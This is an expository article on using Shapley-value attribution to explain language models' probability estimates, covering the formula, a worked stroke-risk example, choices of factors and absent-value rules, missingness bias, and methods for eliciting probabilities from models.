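# Shapley-value attribution for language model probability estimates

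## What Shapley attribution does with a language model's probability

Shapley attribution divides a model's output among the pieces of information that went into it. The method comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together should share it. Machine learning researchers have used it since about 2010 to explain predictions, and more recently they have applied it to large language models, which will estimate the probability of almost any event a user describes.

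Suppose a user tells a language model that a person is 75, has high blood pressure (hypertension) and smokes, and asks for the risk of a stroke. The model answers 30%. Shapley attribution divides that number among the facts, using only the model's numerical answers. The user asks the same question many times with different selections of the facts, and calculates each fact's share from how the answers change. The user could also ask the model how much of the 30% comes from age, but the reply would be more generated text, which may not match what moved the number even if it sounds plausible.

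### Removing one fact at a time

One shortcut is to delete the patient's age from the record, ask the model again, and credit age with the drop in probability. This works when each fact has the same effect whatever other facts the model is given, but otherwise it can be badly wrong. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) shows this with the expression "1 OR 1", which is 1 if either input is 1. Hiding either input leaves the answer at 1, so the removal test gives neither any credit, although together they determine the answer. Facts in a medical record can overlap similarly. "Has hypertension" and "takes blood pressure tablets" give mostly the same information, so deleting either one may barely change the estimate.

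When facts reinforce each other, the removal test assigns too much total credit rather than too little. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives an example with two inputs where the output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the test assigns each input a credit of 1, for a total of 2, when there is only 1 to divide between them.

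Starting from nothing and adding single facts reverses the errors. The reinforcing pair now gets no credit. In the OR case, if the covered inputs are coin flips, the chance of a 1 is 3/4 with both covered, and uncovering either one raises it to certainty. Each input therefore gets 1/4, although the total rise is only 1/4. With two inputs, averaging the two tests corrects this. Each input of the OR gets 1/8 and each of the reinforcing pair gets 1/2, so the shares add up to the total rise. With three or more inputs there are also intermediate combinations, and the Shapley formula sets the weight of each.

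### The formula

A *factor* (a player, in game theory) is one piece of information in the prompt, and the user wants to measure how it affects the probability. The *background set* is the subset of other factors present when the user adds a factor or leaves it out. The *value function* assigns one number to every subset of factors. Here that number is the *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the probability p in the model's answer. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has about −2.2 and 90% has about +2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which helps when adding them.

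A *logit difference* is the log-odds with a factor minus the log-odds without it, for one background set ("logit" is another word for log-odds). A factor's *contribution*, its Shapley value, is the average of its logit differences over all the orders in which the user could add the factors. For age, this means adding the factors to the prompt one by one in every possible order and averaging the change in log-odds when age is added. Lloyd Shapley, the mathematician who devised the value, described it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

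In symbols, with n factors and a value function v, the contribution of factor i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every background set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The bracket at the end is the logit difference. The fraction with factorials is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: they can come in |S|! arrangements, and the factors after i in (n − |S| − 1)! arrangements. With three factors, the empty background set and the one with both other factors each get a weight of 1/3, and the two sets with a single factor get 1/6 each.

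### A worked example

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. Three factors have eight subsets, so the user asks the model eight questions, one for each subset.

| Facts in the prompt | Probability of stroke | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.02 | −3.892 |
| age | 0.10 | −2.197 |
| hypertension | 0.06 | −2.752 |
| smoking | 0.04 | −3.178 |
| age, hypertension | 0.25 | −1.099 |
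| age, smoking | 0.15 | −1.735 |
| hypertension, smoking | 0.10 | −2.197 |
| all three | 0.30 | −0.847 |

The log-odds in the first row are the *base logit*, the starting point for measuring contributions. The log-odds rise by 3.04 from the first row to the last, and Shapley attribution divides this increase among the three factors. The factors can be added to the prompt in six orders, and each order divides the increase differently.

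| Order of adding | Age | Hypertension | Smoking | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| age, hypertension, smoking | 1.69 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 3.04 |
| age, smoking, hypertension | 1.69 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 3.04 |
| hypertension, age, smoking | 1.65 | 1.14 | 0.25 | 3.04 |
| hypertension, smoking, age | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0.55 | 3.04 |
| smoking, age, hypertension | 1.44 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 3.04 |
| smoking, hypertension, age | 1.35 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 3.04 |
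| average (the contribution) | 1.53 | 1.02 | 0.49 | 3.04 |

So age accounts for about half of the increase in log-odds as the probability rises from 2% to 30%. This does not mean that age contributes 15 of the 30 percentage points, because the 2% was there before any factor and log-odds do not convert into percentage points at a fixed rate. Each factor's share of the log-odds does convert into a multiplier on the odds. The odds of a stroke rise 21-fold, from 1:49 to 3:7, and in this division age multiplies them by about 4.6, hypertension by 2.8 and smoking by 1.6.

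The shortcuts don't add up to the total in log-odds either. Removing each fact from the full set and adding up the losses gives about 2.5, while adding up the effects of each fact on its own gives about 3.5, so the three facts overlap somewhat. In percentage points, the facts seem to reinforce each other in the same eight answers. Removing them one at a time lowers the probability by 20, 15 and 5 points, which adds up to 40, more than the full rise of 28. Whether factors overlap or reinforce each other depends partly on the scale.

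Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that the formula can also be read as splitting every *interaction*, meaning the dependence of one factor's effect on which others are present, equally among the factors involved. Age alone raises the log-odds by 1.695. Age and smoking together raise them by 0.251 less than the sum of their separate effects. The formula assigns age half of that shortfall, half of a 0.042 shortfall with hypertension, and a third of a 0.052 shortfall that appears only when all three factors are present. Subtracting these shares leaves 1.531, the same contribution as before.

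### Four properties, and how much they settle

Every row of the second table adds up to 3.04 because each step starts where the last one stopped, so the average must add up to 3.04 as well. This is *additivity*: the base logit plus all the contributions equals the log-odds for the full set of facts. Another property is symmetry, by which two factors that change the answer equally against every background set get equal contributions. A factor that never changes the answer gets zero. And the rule is linear, so that if one value function is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs. Linearity has a practical use: averaging the log-odds from ten runs and then dividing them gives the same result as dividing each run separately and averaging the contributions. (The names can confuse. Game theorists say "efficiency" for what is here called additivity, and often "additivity"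 for linearity.)

No other rule has all four properties. This uniqueness is the main argument for the method, and it is a good one if you accept all four as requirements. Symmetry is debatable when facts overlap. If "has hypertension" and "takes blood pressure tablets" are interchangeable to the model, they split the credit equally, even though the condition is the reason for the tablets and a doctor might want to credit the condition alone. Some researchers have deliberately given up a property. In *SyntaxShap*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) measured how each word of a sentence affects the probability of the next word, using only subsets of words that respect the sentence's grammatical structure. Their scores no longer add up to the model's output, which they accepted in order to compare word groups that make grammatical sense.

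### From game theory to language models

Shapley published the value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. He wanted to measure what playing a game is worth to someone deciding whether to enter it, and he derived a single answer from three axioms, which later authors usually restate as the four properties above. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to classifiers in 2010, treating the values of a patient's or a passenger's attributes as the players. Their 2014 paper, *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, refined a way of estimating contributions from randomly drawn orders, since the number of subsets doubles with every added factor. In a test with 122 people, the explanations seemed to improve their understanding of a model.

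SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework and software library, made the method popular. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) noticed that six existing explanation methods had the same form, a base value plus one number per input. They showed that only the Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions on explanations of that form. One condition is that an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before, regardless of which other inputs are present. Several of the existing methods could violate this condition.

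Amara and colleagues released SyntaxShap in February 2024 and tested it on the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. *Wait, It's All Token Noise?* (Mohammadi, 2024), a working paper whose first version appeared a month later, treats parts of a prompt as players. The prompt presents a choice between a cheap, slow flight and a fast, expensive one, and the value function is the probability that the model picks the cheap one. The players include words like "the" and "flight" as well as prices and travel times, because Mohammadi wanted to know whether the model's choice depended on the information or on the phrasing.

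*Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen and colleagues, January 2026) uses the Shapley formula to measure how much whole facts, such as "age 79" in a question about stroke, contribute to the probability that a model writes in its answer. The method, called PRISM, also adds these contributions to a base logit to produce a new estimate.

### What changes with a language model

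Language models suit the formula better in one respect than the models the method was first applied to. The formula needs an output for every subset of the factors, but an ordinary statistical model built for ten inputs cannot run on four. Researchers could either train a separate model for every subset or fill in the missing values, typically by averaging the model's output over many possible ones. Lundberg and Lee filled in the values because "most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input values". With a language model, the user can delete a line from the prompt and still get an answer, without retraining the model or drawing substitute values from a data set. The prompt can even contain no facts at all, which is how the invented example got its 2%.

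With a language model, the value function is no longer fixed. The same question asked twice may well get two different probabilities, because the model usually generates text with some randomness. Naudot and colleagues examined how this affects additivity, symmetry and the zero property, and found that only additivity is at risk. Additivity depends on each intermediate answer appearing twice, as the end of one step and the start of the next, so that it cancels. Suppose the model gives 10% for age alone when the user is measuring the contribution of age, but 12% when the user asks again to measure that of hypertension. The two answers differ by 0.20 in log-odds, so the steps in that order miss the total by the same amount. Naudot and colleagues therefore store the answer for each subset and reuse it. This restores additivity exactly, but each stored answer is still a single random draw, so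 a new run could give different contributions.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, avoided the problem by attributing the output of a surrogate model. They described 20,000 simulated patients to three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and collected ten estimates of cardiovascular risk per patient from each. They then fitted a linear regression to the answers and applied SHAP to the regression, which always returns the same output for the same patient. The contributions are stable, but they describe the regression rather than the language models. A linear regression with one term per factor cannot represent an interaction, so it would miss the overlap between age and smoking in the example above.

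Mohammadi also found that slightly rephrasing the flight question, without changing its meaning, almost doubled the probability that Llama-2-70B-Chat chose the expensive flight. A set of contributions therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, and he urges researchers to publish the prompt template with their results.

Irrelevant facts can also change a model's answer. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) asked four models to score the hospitalization risk of 50 synthetic psychiatric patients. They started with 15 clinically relevant facts and added up to 50 irrelevant ones, such as eye color or a liking for chocolate, averaging five answers each time. GPT-4o mini's scores drifted further from their starting point as irrelevant facts were added, under all four wordings of the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable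 drift under most of them. If Shapley attribution gave eye color a contribution of 0.2 for a model like GPT-4o mini, that would not be an error in the attribution. The zero property covers only factors that never change the model's answer, and eye color would have changed it.

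## Choosing the factors and what replaces an absent one

Before querying the model, the user has to decide which facts are factors and what the prompt will contain when one is absent. Either choice can change the contributions, even for the same model and patient.

### Which facts become factors

Choosing the factors is easiest when the user wrote the prompt. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5-turbo answer a Bank of England survey in the role of British households. Each prompt described a respondent (age, income, housing and so on) and listed recent price rises: 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafes, 88% for energy and about 5% for everything else. The model then chose a range for inflation over the past year. The researchers wanted to know how much each price rise contributed to the answer, so they made the price rises the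 factors. The description of the respondent stayed in every prompt, so it could affect the answers but could not be assigned a contribution.

Choosing factors from a table of patient data is nearly as easy, since each column is a candidate. Nan and colleagues apply two criteria in PRISM. The factors should not overlap, so that the same information does not count twice, and together they should cover the information the model needs for its estimate. For tables, they use the columns that remain after removing duplicates, and they replace codes with words the model would understand, such as "ATA" with "Atypical Angina".

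Free text has no columns to use as factors, so PRISM first prompts a language model for the smallest set of aspects that the task requires, with instructions that they must not overlap or leave anything out. The model then summarizes the source text under each aspect, and each summary becomes one factor. To predict whether the price of an apple variety would rise in 2025, Nan and colleagues used a trade association's annual report and seven aspects: production, market demand, storage, imports and exports, government policy, costs, and competition from other varieties.

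Their summaries for the Honeycrisp apple show how hard it is to avoid overlap. The US visa program for seasonal farm workers appears under government policy, because growers want to reform it, and again under costs, because it sets wages. Falling retail prices appear under both demand and costs, and the storage summary also includes a warning about weak demand. Storage received a contribution of −1.09 and demand −0.55, but part of the storage figure reflects the bad news about demand.

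One summary can also contain facts that move the estimate in opposite directions. The "costs" summaries for Honeycrisp and Granny Smith both report that labor makes up about 60% of production costs and that fertilizer prices rose 92% in a decade, but the contribution of costs was +0.26 for Honeycrisp and −0.37 for Granny Smith. High costs could push prices up, but the Granny Smith summary also includes a 45% fall in growers' prices, which may explain the difference. A user has to read the summary as well as the contribution to find this possible explanation.

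The summaries also change from run to run. Nan and colleagues call the extraction "highly stochastic". For the apples, they repeated the extraction and the estimate ten times and averaged the results. Averaging steadies the probability more than it steadies the contributions, because the factor "costs" may cover a somewhat different set of facts in each run.

### How finely to divide the information

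Even when factors do not overlap, their number affects the result. Suppose an output is 1 when three facts are all present and 0 otherwise. If each fact is a separate factor, each gets 1/3. If the user merges two of the facts into one factor, that factor and the remaining fact each get 1/2, so the merged pair receives 1/2 rather than 2/3. The pair's share changes because Shapley values split an interaction equally among the factors involved, regardless of how many facts each factor contains. Merging can have this effect when three or more facts interact, but not when the interactions are only between pairs of facts.

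Anesti and colleagues merged food and restaurant prices into one factor, which cut the number of combinations from 16 to 8. They justify this by the linearity of the Shapley formula, but linearity does not guarantee that a merged factor's contribution equals the sum of its parts' separate contributions. The merged factor is sensible, but using it can also change the contribution of energy.

The choice of factors can have a large effect. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, the revised version of his working paper on flight choices, Mohammadi (2024) gave the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B sixteen versions of the flight question with different prices and travel times. He summed the absolute values of all the contributions and calculated the share that went to the two prices and two travel times. He then repeated this with the same prompts divided into larger pieces.

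| Factors | Number of factors | Median share of prices and travel times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| every word separately | 49 | 19.1% |
| ten spans, each price or time with the words around it | 10 | 40.8% |
| the four prices and times, all other words pooled | 5 | 64.7% |

The model's answers to the complete questions are the same in all three rows. With ten spans, "costs $200" is one factor, so the price's share includes the credit for the word "costs". With everything else pooled, words that push toward Flight A cancel words that push toward Flight B before Mohammadi calculates the share. Pooling also changes how the formula splits interactions. If a price affects the answer only when ten particular words are present, it gets 1/11 of that joint effect when every word is a factor and half when the ten words are pooled.

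None of the three shares is the true one, and Mohammadi reports each share with the factors that produced it. He wants to know how much the wording matters, so he includes it as a factor. Someone who wants to know how facts affect a stroke estimate can make each fact a factor and keep the question and instructions fixed, as PRISM does.

### What "absent" can mean

There are several ways to make a factor absent. The table shows them for the age of the 75-year-old stroke patient.

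| Rule for an absent factor | What the prompt contains | What the contribution of age measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| leave it out | nothing about age | the effect of mentioning the age |
| write "unknown" | "age: unknown" | the effect of giving an age rather than marking it as missing |
| placeholder | a symbol such as "_" | the effect of replacing the symbol with the age |
| reference instance | "age: 40" | the effect of being 75 rather than 40 |
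| average over typical values | many ages from a population, one per query | the effect of being 75 rather than a typical age |
| average over conditional values | many ages that are likely given the other facts in the prompt | what the age adds to what those facts already suggest about it |

Two of these rules gave very different results in the inflation study. When Anesti and colleagues left out the price facts, the model's mean estimate of inflation was 3.18%. When they replaced the price rises with zeros, it was 0.07%. With the real price rises, it was about 10.8%. The total to be divided among the price facts is therefore about 7.6 percentage points if absent facts are left out and about 10.7 if zeros replace them.

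When the prompt contains no price facts, the model relies on what it learned in training, whereas entering zeros tells the model that prices have not moved. Anesti and colleagues note that the right reference depends on the question. To measure the effect of high energy prices when everything else is normal, they suggest using long-run averages for the other prices. Leaving facts out also gives different models different starting points. When they asked later OpenAI models the same question without price facts, the average answer rose by about three percentage points with each additional year in release date.

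Leaving a fact out usually produces the most natural prompt, as long as the whole fact is removed. In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) attribute the predictions of a language model they fine-tuned on table rows written as text, and they always delete the label together with its value. Deleting only the "5" from "Age: 50" could leave "Age: 0", which would give a false age instead of omitting it.

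The model may still infer the missing fact from those that remain. If a prompt omits the patient's age but mentions retirement and blood pressure tablets, it still describes someone who is probably old. Hypertension alone suggests an older person, so when a model raises its stroke estimate on reading "hypertension", part of the rise may come from the age it implies. Age then gets less credit, because some of its effect is credited to the other facts. This is reasonable if the user wants to know what information each fact gave the model, but misleading if the user wants to know how the model treats age and hypertension separately.

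A reference instance largely prevents such inferences. If the prompt contains "age: 40" whenever the real age is absent, the comparison is between the model's estimates for a 40-year-old with hypertension and a 40-year-old without it. However, some combinations become strange, such as a retired 40-year-old with grown-up grandchildren, and the model's estimates for strange cases may not reveal much about its estimates for ordinary ones.

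Averaging over conditional values avoids the strange combinations, because the user draws each missing value from its distribution given the facts still in the prompt. Mohammadi considers that distribution intractable for the words of a prompt, though a user with a table of patients could at least estimate which ages go with which conditions. Mohammadi also notes that under this rule a word can receive credit just because it predicts other words that the model uses.

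### Missingness bias

The version of PRISM for tables puts many background sets into one table and has the model rate all the rows in a single query. An absent factor still leaves a cell in its row. Nan and colleagues report that leaving the cell blank or filling it with "unknown" or "not provided" biases the model, which may overestimate a person's risk of a disease just because some information is missing. They give no measurements, so the size of the effect is unclear. The effect is at least plausible, since real records often lack data for reasons related to the patient's health.

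Researchers call this kind of distortion *missingness bias*, a systematic shift in a model's predictions that occurs because inputs with parts removed do not look like its training data. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly finds a tumor in a full brain scan. When they black out irrelevant regions, it switches to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. Any attribution that used this answer would credit the irrelevant regions with detecting the tumor.

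The bias is measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the model predicts each class on complete inputs and how often it does so on inputs with randomly removed parts. The divergence is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. This measure can count sensible behavior as bias. Strokes are rare, so if most facts about each patient are missing, a good forecaster will predict "no stroke" for almost everyone, which also changes the frequencies.

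Their correction doesn't change the model. It replaces z, the list of the model's scores (logits) for the possible answers, with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. The user fits W and b on pairs of complete and incomplete inputs, so that the corrected prediction for the incomplete input matches the model's uncorrected prediction for the complete one. The bias tends to grow as more of the input is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate fit for each fraction removed, such as 10% or 20%.

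They tested this on medical images, tables and two sets of medical exam questions. For the exam questions, they used the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". The correction reduced the measured bias without reducing accuracy, and often reduced the bias more than retraining the model did. But their main test of whether the attributions improve used only brain scans. For language models, they present a case study with GPT-4o-mini, in which the correction made "hematuria" (blood in the urine) more important to one answer and "suprapubic" less important. That seems medically sensible, though they say experts would need to check it.

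A PRISM user could not apply the correction directly, because it needs the model's scores for each possible answer, and PRISM uses numbers that the model writes in its reply. The user could try fitting a similar shift to the log-odds of those numbers, but Sridhar and colleagues did not test this and left models without available scores to future work.

### Choosing a reference instance

Nan and colleagues fill in each absent factor from a reference instance rather than leaving it "unknown". The reference values are close to the population average or are the most common category. For strokes, the reference is a 40-year-old man with no hypertension or heart disease, a body mass index of 24 and no history of smoking. In one of their examples, a contribution of 1.17 for "age 82" therefore means that being 82 rather than 40 raised the log-odds by 1.17 on average.

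A factor that equals its reference value gets zero because adding it changes nothing in the table. One patient in the examples, like the reference instance, has no heart disease and so gets zero for it. The model still uses heart disease, since another patient, who has it, gets 1.17. A zero is informative when the factor differs from its reference value. Three of the patients live in a city while the reference instance lives in the countryside, and all three get zero for place of residence. The contributions alone do not distinguish these two kinds of zero, so anyone who publishes contributions should also publish the reference instance.

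Average values also do not guarantee an average prediction. For the stroke reference instance, the model's mean estimate over five queries was 0.1%, while 4.87% of the patients in the data set had had a stroke. Risk is concentrated in people who are old or ill, and the reference instance is neither. Contributions measured from it therefore explain why a patient is at higher risk than a healthy 40-year-old, but not why the patient is at higher risk than patients in general.

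Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, proposes choosing reference cases by the model's predictions for them. To explain why the model gives this patient 30% rather than its usual estimate, the values that replace absent factors should come from real cases that receive roughly the usual estimate. The user runs the model on a collection of observed cases, picks, say, the 100 with predictions closest to the average, and adjusts the selection slightly to bring its mean prediction as close to that average as possible. When factors are absent, the user averages the model's output over their values in these cases.

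A small example shows why the average input is an unsuitable reference. Let the model be f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The prediction at the average input, (0, 0), is 1, but the average prediction is 2, because the variance of x₁ adds 1 to the mean of the squared term. With the average input as the reference, the contributions add up to f − 1. With the proposed selection, they add up to f − 2, the difference from the average prediction.

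The selected cases also stay the same from run to run, whereas many SHAP users draw a random sample of cases as their reference. Hentschel found that new random samples of 100 images changed the contributions by about 10% of their typical size for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits.

One drawback of the proposal is that cases with an average prediction need not have average inputs. In the same small example, their x₂ averages about 0.56 rather than 0, so an ordinary x₂ of 0 gets a contribution of about −0.56. Hentschel acknowledges that combining the patient's values with those of a reference case can still produce strange combinations. The tests cover only the small formula and the digit network. For a language model, 100 reference cases would require up to 100 answers for each subset of factors, whereas PRISM's single reference instance requires one.

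### How much the placeholder matters

The exact replacement may not matter much for some conclusions. In his main results, Mohammadi replaced each absent word with an underscore. For Qwen and the sixteen flight questions, he also tried an empty string and five sets of random tokens as replacements, and two other scales, the probability and its logarithm. The median share of prices and travel times was 19.1% originally and stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% under these eight alternatives, while regrouping the words changed it far more.

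The credit of individual words was less stable. Of the 784 word credits across the sixteen questions, only 554 to 586 kept their sign with the other placeholders, so at least a quarter reversed. Many of the reversals may involve credits close to zero, where the sign means little. But the ranking of the words also changed, with median rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.67. The two other scales had a smaller effect, and 684 to 695 credits kept their sign.

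So the finding that prices and travel times get less than half of the word-level credit does not depend on the underscore, but a claim that one particular word pushes the model toward Flight A might. These checks cover one model and remove words rather than whole facts. The rule for absent factors could matter less when whole facts are removed, because the remaining prompt is easier to read than a line of underscores. But the gap between 3.18% and 0.07% that Anesti and colleagues found suggests that the rule can still matter a great deal.

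## Getting a probability from the model

Once the user has chosen the factors and a rule for absent ones, each background set has a prompt. There are four common ways to turn the model's response to that prompt into a number.

| Method | Access needed | Noise | If the model reasons first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| probabilities of two answer tokens | open weights, or a service that returns token probabilities | very little | probabilities move close to 0 or 1 |
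| probability stated in text | any model | few distinct values, which can vary between runs | still gives graded values, but they vary with the reasoning |
| rating on a scale | any model | at most one value per point on the scale, and can vary between runs | same as for a stated probability |
| frequency of an answer over repeated samples | any model, with many queries | large unless there are many samples | gives the share of runs that end in each answer |

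### Reading the probability of an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The user can ask for a one-word answer, "Yes" or "No", and read the probabilities of those two words. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.24 and "No" has 0.56, while other words share the rest. Rescaled to sum to one, the two become 0.30 and 0.70. Rescaling does not change their ratio, so the log-odds are ln(0.24/0.56) = −0.85 either way.

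Mohammadi reads the tokens "A" and "B" in this way for his flight questions. This involves no random draw, so there is little noise. For three of his four models, technical changes such as processing a prompt alongside different prompts altered the log-odds by less than a millionth. For Qwen 3.8 27B, such changes altered the log-odds by up to 0.31, more than many of the effects a user might want to measure.

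The two tokens may also have only a small share of the total probability. On at least one of the 48 complete questions, "A" and "B" together had only 5% of Gemma 4 12B's probability, although the median share was above 99.99%. When the share is small, the log-odds compare two answers that the model would rarely give.

A more basic problem is that the probability of the word "Yes" may not be the model's estimate of the risk. If a model puts a patient's stroke risk at 30%, the best one-word answer to "Will this patient have a stroke?" is "No", and the model could give that answer with near certainty. This matters to someone who wants to attribute a risk estimate, though not to Mohammadi, who wants to know which flight the model picks.

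Some services return only a few token probabilities, or none. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT returned at most the five most likely tokens in mid-2025 and Gemini returned none. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, list OpenAI and Claude among the services that return none. However, the experiments in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) include token probabilities from GPT-5.2, so access may depend on the model as well as the company. If a service returns a short list that omits "Yes", the probability of "Yes" is unknown rather than zero.

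### Asking for a number

Asking the model to write a probability works with any model and lets it reason first, as *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) notes. The main drawback is that models use few of the available numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

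These are ratings of the model's own answers, and such ratings may cluster more than estimates of uncertain events. But Nan and colleagues report similar clustering for hospital readmissions, where directly prompted models such as GPT-4.1-mini often gave 0.35 or 0.65 to different patients. Some of this repetition may come from their method, because in some of the direct prompts the model chose a phrase rather than a number, and they converted "somewhat unlikely" to 0.35 and "somewhat likely" to 0.65.

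Repeated values distort an attribution. If a fact should raise the estimate from 0.35 to 0.42 but the model writes 0.35 with and without the fact, the logit difference is zero. If a slightly stronger fact moves the answer from 0.35 to 0.65, the difference is 1.24.

One remedy is to ask the model several times and average its answers. Another, which needs token probabilities, is to average over the digits the model might have written. Merdjanovska and colleagues calculate the expected tens and units digits. If the tens digit is 3 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4, and the units digit is equally likely to be 0 or 5, the result is 34 + 2.5 = 36.5. This treats the digits as independent, which is only approximately true. On a set of movie reviews, the method increased the number of distinct values Qwen3-32B produced from 8 to 630. Across four data sets, it was about as good as averaging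 four stated confidences for deciding which answers to reject, and it used a quarter of the computation.

A coarser scale can help, up to a point. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence ratings separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, relative to the model's accuracy. On their measure, GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 on a 0–100 scale, 0.95 on a 0–20 scale and 0.90 on a 0–10 scale. The 0–5 scale was worst for every model. The differences are modest, but they suggest that ten points are too few.

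### Counting repeated answers

The researcher can also ask a yes-or-no question many times and count how often the answer is "Yes". Mohammadi suggests this for closed models, with replies restricted to the two allowed answers. He warns that if the restriction is a required answer format, the format's description becomes part of the prompt, so the researcher should report it.

Counting needs many queries. With 10 samples and a true frequency of 30%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, or 0.7 in log-odds. With 100 samples, it is still about 0.2 in log-odds. Rare answers need even more samples. If the true frequency of "Yes" is 2%, there is a 13% chance that 100 samples contain no "Yes", and a frequency of zero has no finite log-odds. Since every background set needs its own samples, counting is usually the method that takes the most compute.

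Merdjanovska and colleagues found the frequency hardly informative with only four samples. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 66% for a single stated confidence.

### Do stated and token probabilities agree?

Earlier studies disagreed about whether stated or token probabilities are better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives one likely reason. Kim and Kang took answers from five open-weight models to four sets of questions, along with the models' stated confidence, and measured the token probability of each answer after different preceding text.

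Token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones 57% of the time when only the plain question came before the answer, and 76% of the time after the original prompt, which also asked for a confidence. Stated confidence did so 70% of the time, which was better than token probability after the plain question but worse after the original prompt. The average token probability rose from 0.15 with the plain question to 0.73 with the original prompt, although the answers were the same. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the text before the answer clearly reversed which method ranked answers better.

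The effect may be smaller for a choice between "Yes" and "No". Kim and Kang's answers were short phrases, and a model can split its probability among several wordings of the same answer. Still, contributions based on token probabilities could differ from those based on stated probabilities for the same patient, so a user should say which kind of probability they used.

### When the model reasons first

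Many current models reason in text before answering, which makes their token probabilities nearly useless for attribution. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked two open-weight models whether each of 3,228 patients would die in hospital. Without reasoning, the probability of the more likely answer varied between 0.5 and 1. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned first, that probability was at least 0.9998 for every patient.

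In 72% of cases, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the answer repeated it. A probability of 0.9998 has log-odds of 8.5, so a fact that reverses the verdict changes the log-odds by at least 17. The smaller changes from other facts may not mean much.

In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), models that take images as well as text also became almost certain of their answers after one round of reasoning and answering. Stopping the reasoning early may not help either. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), the probability that gpt-oss-20b gave to its final answer on math problems usually jumped from its level without reasoning to its final level, often within one sentence.

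Mohammadi switched reasoning off, or set it to its lowest strength for Muse Glimmer, so that the first token would be the answer. The contributions therefore describe the model with little or no reasoning, and it might weigh the same facts differently if it reasoned more. Jang and colleagues instead trained a model to write the evidence for each outcome separately and then answer without first stating a verdict. This kept the probabilities graded but requires retraining the model.

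Having the model state a probability avoids this problem, because it can reason at length and still write "30%". The number then depends on which reasoning the model happens to produce. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran a forecasting system five times on whether a map website would display the name "Gulf of America" by a certain date. The average was 0.57 and the standard deviation 0.20, with one run ending at 0.28. The system also searched the web, so some of the spread came from different search results.

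### PRISM's comparative prompt

Nan and colleagues try to reduce noise by asking for two estimates in the same query, which they call comparative prompting. For the factor "age 79" and a stroke, the procedure is:

1. Draw a background set, such as hypertension, female and a body mass index of 22.3.
2. Describe two people in one prompt. Person A has only the background set, and person B has the background set plus age 79.
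3. Ask the model for each person's probability of a stroke.
4. Calculate the logit difference, and average it over many background sets.

Their reasoning is that either estimate may be wrong while the relation between them is about right. Suppose that in one query the model gives both people twice the correct odds. This adds 0.69 to both log-odds and cancels in the subtraction. With separate queries, the error might affect only one estimate, and the difference would be off by 0.69.

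In support, Nan and colleagues cite studies in which language models ranked or compared items more reliably than they estimated probabilities. But a ranking shows only that B's risk is higher than A's, while a contribution also depends on how much higher it is. Placing two nearly identical people side by side also draws attention to their one difference, which could exaggerate it. Nan and colleagues suggest that paired comparisons "amplify" small differences, which they consider useful for telling similar wines apart, but in attribution this would make contributions too large. They compare PRISM as a whole with direct prompting, so the effect of pairing alone is unknown. Pairing also allows the same background set to receive different estimates in different queries, which can break additivity.

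In the prompts printed in the paper's appendix, however, the model gives a score from 1 ("very unlikely") to 10 ("very likely") instead of a probability. For tables of patients or borrowers, one prompt contains ten pairs, and the model briefly analyzes and scores each of the 20 records.

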